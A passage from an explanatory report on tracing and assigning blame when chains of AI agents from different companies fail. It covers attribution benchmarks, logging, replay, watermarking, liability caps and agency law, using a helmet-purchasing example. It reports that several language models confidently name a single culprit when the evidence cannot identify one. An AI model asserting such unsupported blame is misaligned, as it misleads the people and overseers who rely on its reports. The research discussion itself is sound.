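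Bakish and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of their answers on short logs fall within three steps of the labelled step. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that range can cover seven steps of a ten-step log. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out of their own near-miss test for this reason.

The methods are more useful over many failures than for one. On the long logs, even the 2025 methods all correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that failed most often. A company that runs thousands of orders a week could find its weakest agent this way. But the firm orders helmets only about once a month, so it would wait years for enough failures.

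### What the record has to contain

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from those outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. For each run, it includes every agent's instructions and inputs, the tool logs, the system's design and software to repeat the run.

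Other papers have quoted TraceElephant for gains of up to 76.5 per cent from full traces, but these are relative gains. The strongest method that only reads the trace found the step that caused the failure in about 30 per cent of cases with everything available, and in 17 per cent with the inputs and system description removed, a difference of 13 percentage points. Full traces also raised accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 54 to 66 per cent. Inputs mattered more than the system description, since removing them alone cut step accuracy to 19 per cent. Without an agent's input, it is hard to tell whether its bad choice came from bad information it received from upstream.

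Early errors were also harder to locate in at least one of the three systems. For Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8 per cent when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52 per cent when it fell in the last third. Early planning mistakes often showed no effect until much later. This is a problem for delegation because Xu and colleagues found that when a user's limit was lost, it was usually lost at the first handoff.

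*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) distinguishes whether the record of a run shows that it failed from whether it shows where the failure began. Zhu and Pu generated 312 artificial runs in which a team of components has to update one record, such as an order. In 216 of them, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. The error goes unnoticed until a later component uses the reference to update the wrong record and a final check reports the mismatch. In the purchasing chain, B might pick the code for another of the firm's building sites, and nobody would notice until the van arrived there.

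Zhu and Pu kept each run fixed and varied only the evidence that five language models saw. With the full record, the models found the step where the fault began in between 33.8 per cent of cases (Qwen 3.7 Max) and 97.2 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5). Three restricted versions kept fields such as the type of each event, the tool used and whether each step succeeded. Two of these follow OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, which are conventions for logging software and AI applications. With the restricted versions, the models still detected nearly every failure, but they found its origin in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. They almost always chose the step that updated the wrong record, which was a symptom of the earlier fault.

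When Zhu and Pu hid only the reference that each component had chosen, accuracy fell to zero for every model. The design explains part of the drop, because the faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault began. With the choices hidden, the two runs in a pair look identical, so nobody could get more than half of the runs right. The models got none right because they nearly always blamed the component that followed the reference.

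The models needed only a much smaller record, showing who acted, what each component chose, where the available options came from, and what the final check expected and found. With it, all five identified the origin in at least 86.1 per cent of cases. However, the researchers planted these faults, so each has exactly one origin. On 218 of TraceElephant's natural failures, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of cases, even with the fuller version of the record.

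### When each company holds its own part

None of these three benchmarks tests the purchasing chain's situation, in which one company has a complete record of its own agent and no records from the others. Who&When contains the outputs of every agent. Chen and colleagues removed the inputs of every agent, and Zhu and Pu hid the same kinds of information from every event.

Zhu and Pu's paired runs still show what to expect if the firm has only A's records and an invoice for 2,180 euros. B may have sent C the wrong weights, or C may have misread the right ones. If B reported nothing about the weights, the firm's records are the same in both cases, so no method can tell which happened, however capable the model it uses.

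A model may name a culprit even when the evidence can't identify one. Zhu and Pu gave the five models paired runs that looked identical and told them to say when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5 per cent of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the error for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and eliminated it for Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol then also declined to answer more of the cases it could have solved. The firm shouldn't treat a confident answer based on its own records as evidence against B or C.

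The companies could join their records instead. Reid and colleagues call the problem a broken attribution chain. They propose that every agent have an identity that any counterparty can trace to a responsible organisation, that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions, and that the participants keep these records in a shared log that reveals tampering. A signature doesn't prove that the recorded events happened, but it is useful for messages between companies. If B signed its message about the weights, C's company can produce it, and B's company can't later claim that it sent a different figure.

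If the companies' joined log contains only times, tool names and success codes, Zhu and Pu's results suggest that it will show that something failed but not why. For the weights, B's company would have to record the figure it chose and the data sheet it came from. It could leave out its prices and its dealings with other suppliers. The companies have to agree on what to record before the order, because they can't later recover information that an agent didn't record.

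### Replaying the run

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is counterfactual replay, which means correcting the step and rerunning the system from that point. In TraceElephant, a model proposed candidate steps from the trace and then checked them by rerunning the system. This raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent but barely changed its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent.

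A single rerun is weak evidence, so Huang and colleagues also continued failed runs without a correction. For agents that behave differently each time, the useful measure is how much a correction raises the success rate, which takes many reruns to estimate.

Replay needs working copies of all the agents that act after the correction, along with the tools and data as they were at the time. In the purchasing chain, no company could rerun the whole order, and rerunning C live twenty times would book twenty real vans. But C's company could rerun its own agent in a test environment, using B's message, the data sheet and the carrier's tariff at the time. If C kept freight under 300 euros in 19 of 20 runs with the right weights and in 3 of 20 with the wrong ones, that would be good evidence that the weights mattered. However, C's company would have an interest in the result, and the test works only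 if the company has kept the model version that C used.

### Graphs of what influenced what

The best recent scores on Who&When's short logs come from reorganising the log before looking for the error. In Bakish and colleagues' method, one model turns the log into a graph. Each node represents one agent's action and summarises what the agent received and produced. A link runs from an earlier action to a later one if the later one reused something from it in a way connected to the failure, and a note on the link describes what went wrong. Another model checks the graph against the log. A third starts at a suspicious action and works backwards, moving the blame to an earlier action only if the log confirms the link.

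For the overspend, it might start at C's booking, follow the link for the weights back to B's message, and stop there because the data sheet was correct. Working backwards like this is more likely to find where an error began than a missed check, so it suits the first definition better than the second.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter links, connecting two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. A model then simulates what would have happened if the agents had acted correctly up to a given step, so nothing has to be rerun. The reported step accuracy on Who&When is up to 8.27 per cent better than that of rival methods. Simulation is safe and takes little compute, but its accuracy depends on how well a language model can predict other agents' behaviour.

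Both methods need only the log, and Who&When's logs omit the agents' inputs, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their prompts or give anyone access to their software. But someone needs the text of every agent's work in one place, and B's company may refuse to share its part. Each company could perhaps build the graph for its own agents and share only the links to other companies' agents. Neither paper tests this, and a company could leave out links that implicate its agents.

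### Marks in the text itself

Sometimes no records are left, for example because someone pasted an agent's answer into an email and the link to the logs disappeared. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case, called implicit execution tracing, which puts the evidence in the wording. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from many candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts these probabilities. Readers won't notice the change, but an auditor with all the keys can measure which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text.

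In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked a model to find the agent responsible for the failure. It succeeded in at most 4.2 per cent of cases without the marks and 21.5 to 24.5 per cent with them, compared with 33 to 54 per cent when the names were still there. These logs still contained every agent's text, far more than the firm would have if it held only a final answer.

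This approach requires companies to share the least of the three. They don't exchange logs or prompts, but each company has to apply the marks whenever its agent writes. A trusted auditor must also hold the keys. A company that rents its model from another provider would need that provider's help, or at least control over how the model picks words. The method assumes that everyone cooperates, and Nian and colleagues treat forged or deliberately removed marks as out of scope.

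Watermarking also fits the purchasing chain poorly. Heavy rewriting removes the marks, and agents in a delegation chain rewrite each other's messages all the time. If B summarises C's report for A, the summary carries B's mark. An invoice or a booking number contains too little free text to carry a mark. Even a perfect result would show only which agent wrote the sentence containing the wrong weight, and a different agent may have introduced the error.

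### Three ways the search can fail

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways causal attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but still not show which step was responsible, or there may be no single decisive step. These problems need different remedies.

The purchasing chain's record is normally incomplete, and joining the companies' records would help. But people can disagree about a failure even when the record is complete. In TraceElephant, annotators had every input and output, yet on their first independent attempt their agreement was 0.72 about the responsible agent and 0.64 about the decisive step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Better models will probably help with such cases, and so would clearer roles. If the contract states that C must compare the weights with the data sheet, nobody has to guess whether C made a mistake by not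 doing so.

Better logging can't help when there is no single decisive step, because the facts are already known. In the earlier order, B and C each kept to the limit of 2,000 euros but together spent 2,050. Spending 50 euros less on either part would have prevented the overspend. Under the first definition, applied literally, either there is no mistake to correct or the mistake is B's, because B spent first. If C had booked the freight before B bought the helmets, the mistake would be C's instead. The budget hadn't been divided between the two parts. If 1,700 euros had been set aside for goods, B's purchase of 1,750 would clearly have been a breach.

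Blame can also be hard to assign when two agents make separate mistakes. Suppose B orders bump caps instead of safety helmets, and C delivers them a week late. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the firm with a failed order, so neither is decisive. As a fallback, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. To apply this rule, the firm has to decide whether late helmets are worse than bump caps delivered on time, and the trace doesn't contain that answer.

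Chen and colleagues' definition always identifies a decisive step, because failure in a failed run is inevitable by the last step, but the result isn't always informative. If the firm had set a ceiling of 1,000 euros, which no supplier could meet, failure would have been inevitable from the start. The decisive step would then be A's first message, even though A only passed on an impossible order.

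### Several defensible answers

Asking which agent caused a failure may therefore be the wrong question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid attributions, because there are several ways to do a task correctly and people expect different strategies. A method has to return a set of steps rather than one agent and one step, and explain why each step counts as a cause from a particular perspective. The researchers then compare that set with the judgements of human experts.

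The helmets arrived a week late because no message down the chain gave a delivery date. One can fault A for omitting the date, B for ordering goods for a building site without asking when work started, or C for choosing the slowest service without asking for a deadline. Each attribution rests on a reasonable view of what a competent agent does, so an annotator who has to choose one is partly choosing between those views.

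The Who&When annotators resolved their disagreements and recorded one answer per run, so a model that names a different but defensible step gets no credit. This must explain some of the low step accuracy reported above, though no one has measured how much. It can't explain the results on long logs, where methods from 2025 often did little better than chance.

The firm can use the whole set for repairs. It can have A always include a deadline, ask B's company to pass deadlines on, and ask C's company to refuse bookings without one. The three companies can make these changes without agreeing on a culprit. But they need a rule for dividing the cost of a week's delay, and the trace can't provide one.

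## Who is answerable for a failure several hops away?

If B's company took on the whole job, the firm can usually hold it responsible for a failure by C, even if nobody can establish what C did. How much money the firm gets back depends on the liability limit in their contract and on whether B's company can pay.

### Causing, authorising and answering

In the order that came to 2,180 euros, B sent C half the true weights and C booked without checking them. Deciding who caused the overspend means working out what would have happened if B or C had acted differently, which even good attribution methods often get wrong. Signed tokens can record whose permission C was using, and so who authorised the booking. Who answers for the overspend depends on what each company promised.

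Reid and colleagues also treat attribution and authorisation as separate practices. They add that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, its guardrails and the business process it carries out, much as a manager answers for a team.

The companies can settle authority and answerability before anything goes wrong, because both depend on records they make in advance. Suppose B's company promised, without conditions, that the purchase would cost at most 2,000 euros. The firm then needs only the contract and the invoice to claim the 180 euros above that limit. It can likewise claim 50 euros for the order on which B spent 1,750 euros and C spent 300, even though that overspend had no single cause. The other companies can argue about the budget among themselves.

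The cause of a failure matters again when a promise has a condition. C's company promised its freight price only for accurate weights, so B's company may have to show that the weights were right before it can recover anything, and here they were wrong. Cause also matters if B's company promised the firm only that its agent would take reasonable care, because the firm then has to find a careless step in records it can't see. A buyer who wants to avoid such arguments can ask for a promise about the outcome.

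### Responsibility that passes up the chain

Tomašev and colleagues hold that responsibility in a delegation chain is transitive, so a delegate answers for the whole task it accepted, including any part it subcontracts. Liability then follows the contracts. If C's work causes the firm a loss, the firm claims from B's company, which claims from C's company. Tomašev and colleagues' scheme for checking work is also recursive, with each party checking its own delegate.

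This rule makes sense because B chose C, agreed the terms and had a chance to check the work, while the firm may not have known that C existed. If B's company could pass liability down the chain, it could protect itself by adding another agent, and the firm might be left with a claim against a company that has no money.

The main objection is that B's company may have no more insight into C than the firm has into B. B's company can also be much smaller than the provider it hires, and Reid and colleagues stress that some failures arise from interactions between agents, with no single agent at fault. These are good reasons not to blame B's company, but weaker reasons to leave the loss with the firm. The firm had even less control, and B's company can at least charge for the risk.

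*RAILS* (2026), a preprint on settling transactions between agents, describes a chain much like the purchasing one. An agent has to book freight within a fee ceiling and delegates the sourcing to a broker agent, which delegates the booking to a carrier agent. *RAILS* argues that unless each handover leaves a structured record, the question of who bears a failure has "no canonical answer". It proposes that both agents sign a new obligation at every handover, and that an agent's permanent record, its "passport", should reflect its choice of delegates as well as its own work. B's reputation would then suffer if it kept hiring poor freight agents.

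An agent's bad record deters its company only if the company can't easily replace the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't apply to them. C's company could retire an agent with a poor record and launch the same software under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having the delegate deposit a stake before it starts, which would put the company's money at risk. The task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within an agreed period and deposits a matching stake. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error that comes to light after that period affects only the delegate's reputation, so the stake would be little help with helmets that crack after six months.

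### Who bears a loss of 3,000 euros

Suppose C sends the helmets to the wrong site, and the firm's crew stands idle at a cost of 3,000 euros. No one disputes that C caused the loss, and each company has agreed to answer for its delegates. But the firm's contract with B's company caps liability at 1,000 euros, and the contract between B's company and C's company caps it at 100. The lower cap is plausible because C's company earns very little on a freight bill of 300 euros.

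| Party | Loss or claim it faces | What it recovers | What it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 3,000 | 1,000 from B's company | 2,000 |
| B's company | 1,000 | 100 from C's company | 900 |
| C's company | 100 | Nothing | 100 |

The firm did nothing wrong and bears two-thirds of the loss, while the company whose agent caused it bears one-thirtieth. In general, each payment is the smaller of the claim and the cap at that hop:

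*P*ₖ = min(*P*ₖ₋₁, *cap*ₖ), where *P*₀ is the original loss

Here *P*₁ is 1,000 euros and *P*₂ is 100. The payments never increase along the chain, so a high cap at a later hop can't make up for a low one before it. If C's company raised its cap to 1,000 euros, it would bear 1,000 and B's company nothing, but the firm would still lose 2,000. The firm would benefit only from a higher cap in its own contract with B's company. Even then, if B's company went bankrupt, the firm could lose the full 3,000.

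The caps also affect how much reason each company has to be careful. Suppose this mistake happens on one order in 200 and an address check, costing 5 euros per order, would prevent it. The mistake costs an average of 15 euros an order, of which the firm bears 10, B's company 4.50 and C's company 0.50. The check is worth making for the chain as a whole, but neither B's company nor C's has a financial reason to pay for it, because each would save less than 5 euros. The firm would gain from the check but can't see C's bookings. It could pay B's company extra to make the check, but would have to trust that B's company did so.

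### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain the distance between the user's intent and the final action leaves an "accountability vacuum", since users can't be expected to audit a delegate many hops away. They suggest that contracts may need liability firebreaks, which are set points in the chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human principal for a new transfer of authority.

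If B's company takes the first option, the firm recovers all 3,000 euros. B's company bears 2,900 of that, assuming it can still claim 100 from C's company. Its average cost from misdirected deliveries rises from 4.50 to 14.50 euros an order, so it will probably charge the firm more. But the five-euro check is now worth making, and the firebreak puts the loss on a company that is well placed to insist on it.

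The agent can't take on liability by itself, because it has no money. B's company has to decide in advance which risks its software may accept on its behalf. A small company may not be able to insure an open-ended promise. The firm would also want evidence that B's company can pay.

If B halts instead, a buyer at the firm might receive a message that C is available, that C's company caps its liability at 100 euros, and that B's company won't cover more than 1,000. This is useful information the buyer wouldn't otherwise have, but approving C could still be little more than a formality, since the buyer knows nothing else about it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people with no real control over the outcome are there only to absorb the liability. They also expect people to approve by habit if requests come too often, so they would reserve requests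 for critical or uncertain decisions. The firebreak is an untested proposal, and they don't specify where in a chain it should go.

### What agency law adds

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on a principal's behalf and under its control. In the purchasing chain, the possible legal agents are therefore B's company and C's company, not their software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules, and courts often follow it, although it is not legislation.

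Under its section on subagency, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Tomašev and colleagues reach the same conclusion about B's company. But the subagent is also an agent of the original principal, so C's company would owe duties directly to the firm, including duties to follow the firm's lawful instructions and not to pass on its confidential information for anyone else's purposes. If C's company leaked the customer list, the firm might have a claim against it even without a contract between them. The firm could also argue that the 100 euro cap doesn't bind it because only B's company agreed to that, though a court might disagree.

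All this applies only if B's company acts on the firm's behalf and under its control. If B's company buys helmets for itself and resells them to the firm at a mark-up, it is probably a seller, and the firm can rely only on their contract. The companies should write down which of these relationships they intend.

The rules also predate software that can appoint its own subagents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the subagency section to AI agents and asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent, whether it may hire people, and whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. The firm can answer these questions in its contract by stating that B may hire only freight agents and must name each one.

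A supplier or carrier outside the chain is concerned instead with whether the firm must honour a purchase made in its name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals contesting such a claim usually argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Either argument can fail, because the principal is bound through apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

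A token could give an agent apparent authority beyond its actual authority. Suppose A gives B a signed token for 2,000 euros but separately tells B to spend no more than 1,500. A supplier who sees only the token could reasonably believe that B may spend 1,800, and the firm might have to pay. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, because it ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe in it. If a supplier accepts B's revoked token because its copy of the revocation list is a few minutes old, it has a fair argument that the sale stands. But if C claims to speak for the firm, and nothing the firm did supports that claim, the supplier can't rely on apparent authority.

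People on the customer list have no contract with B's or C's company. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out three ways in which a principal can owe compensation to outsiders like them:

- Negligent hiring: the principal chose an agent that was likely to cause harm and put it in a position to do so.
- Negligent supervision: the principal failed to train or supervise the agent.
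- Vicarious liability: the principal answers because of its relationship with the agent, whether or not it was careless itself.

Vicarious liability is well established for employers, who control how their employees work. B's company has little control over how C's company works, so a customer would probably have to show that B's company made a careless choice or ignored warnings.

### From software to a person

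Agency law connects companies to each other, but an action by software must first be attributed to a company. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only where a state enacts it.

Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without one, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. Attribution can't be denied just because the result was unexpected. Article 10 adds that, unless other law provides otherwise, nobody escapes the consequences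 of breaking a legal rule just because an automated system did it.

So if C books the wrong van, C's company is responsible for the booking, and its managers can't avoid that by blaming the model. This is true even if the company rents the whole system from a vendor, although it may have a separate claim against the vendor under other law.

Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the company behind it couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Suppose B's software orders 7,000 helmets instead of 70 from a supplier that has never sold B's company more than 100 at a time. The supplier probably can't insist on the sale. If the software orders 90 instead of 70, the order looks normal to the supplier, and B's company will have to take them.

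The Model Law covers only this first link. UNCITRAL's guide separates attribution from liability, leaves agency law as it is, and notes that the person using a system may well be acting for someone else. Whether C's booking also binds B's company or the firm depends on other rules. Companies that want their own attribution procedure may soon have standard wording for it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting model terms for the European Law Institute together with UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute hasn't approved.

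### The EU's value-chain duties

The EU's AI Act instead gives companies duties before anything fails. Most fall on the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces, another company becomes the provider if, for example, it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. A company that rebrands a recruitment agent therefore can't leave the provider's duties with the original developer.

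The amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, rewrote Article 25's rules on cooperation. The original provider must now give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement with its provider that sets out the information and technical access they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines.

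These duties don't apply yet. Article 25 is in Chapter III, Section 3, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page shows, and the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

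Buying helmets isn't a high-risk use, so the purchasing chain will stay outside Article 25 even then. In a chain that ranks job applicants, the article's written agreements would require some of the disclosure that companies in the purchasing chain can refuse. The duty seems harder to apply several hops down. Its literal wording calls for an agreement between the provider and every supplier whose service is used in the system, but an agent might choose its delegate within seconds, and the provider might never learn of the choice. The article also doesn't determine who compensates whom. Its agreements would help an injured company prove its case, but the caps would still apply to any claim under the contracts.

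### Who can act in each tier

Contracts and statutes are of little use if nobody is in a position to enforce them. Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls, and the parties able to use them, depend on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. For their three tiers, that works out as follows:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Who can act |
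|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation, alone |
| Federated governance | Each organisation governs its own, under shared rules | A shared framework or a mediating party | Each organisation, and whoever runs the framework |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or none at all | Each organisation, and groups that adopt common standards |

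If the firm ran A, B and C itself, it could correct C's address check the same afternoon. It would still need to know which manager answers for C, but it would have no other company to claim from. If a vendor supplies the model behind an agent, Reid and colleagues count the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent, so using a vendor's model doesn't by itself move the system into another tier.

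Under federated governance, the firm has no direct power over C, but a marketplace's rules could largely make up for that. They could require every company to keep certain records, accept arbitration and offer a minimum liability cap, and the operator could suspend C's company for refusing. With a minimum cap of 3,000 euros at every hop, the misdirected helmets would cost the firm nothing and C's company the full amount, if it could pay. Members would have to agree to these rules, and companies that benefit from low caps might prefer a different marketplace.

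In an open environment, B might find C through a public directory and never learn which company runs it. Under transitive responsibility, B's company would still answer to the firm, but it would have nobody to claim from and would have to bear the whole payment itself. For such environments, Reid and colleagues recommend distrusting by default and containing and verifying every interaction. They describe voluntary standards as a way to establish some common ground. B's company can protect itself by refusing delegates without an identifiable owner, or by requiring a deposit before handing over the job. The firm can refuse to deal with companies that don't take such precautions.

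A company can also misjudge its tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system may have been built for human customers or suppliers who now use agents of their own. Suppose a company runs every agent in its purchasing department and has always bought from a salesperson at the supplier. If an agent replaces the salesperson, the company's system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern, and its contract with the supplier may not mention agents.
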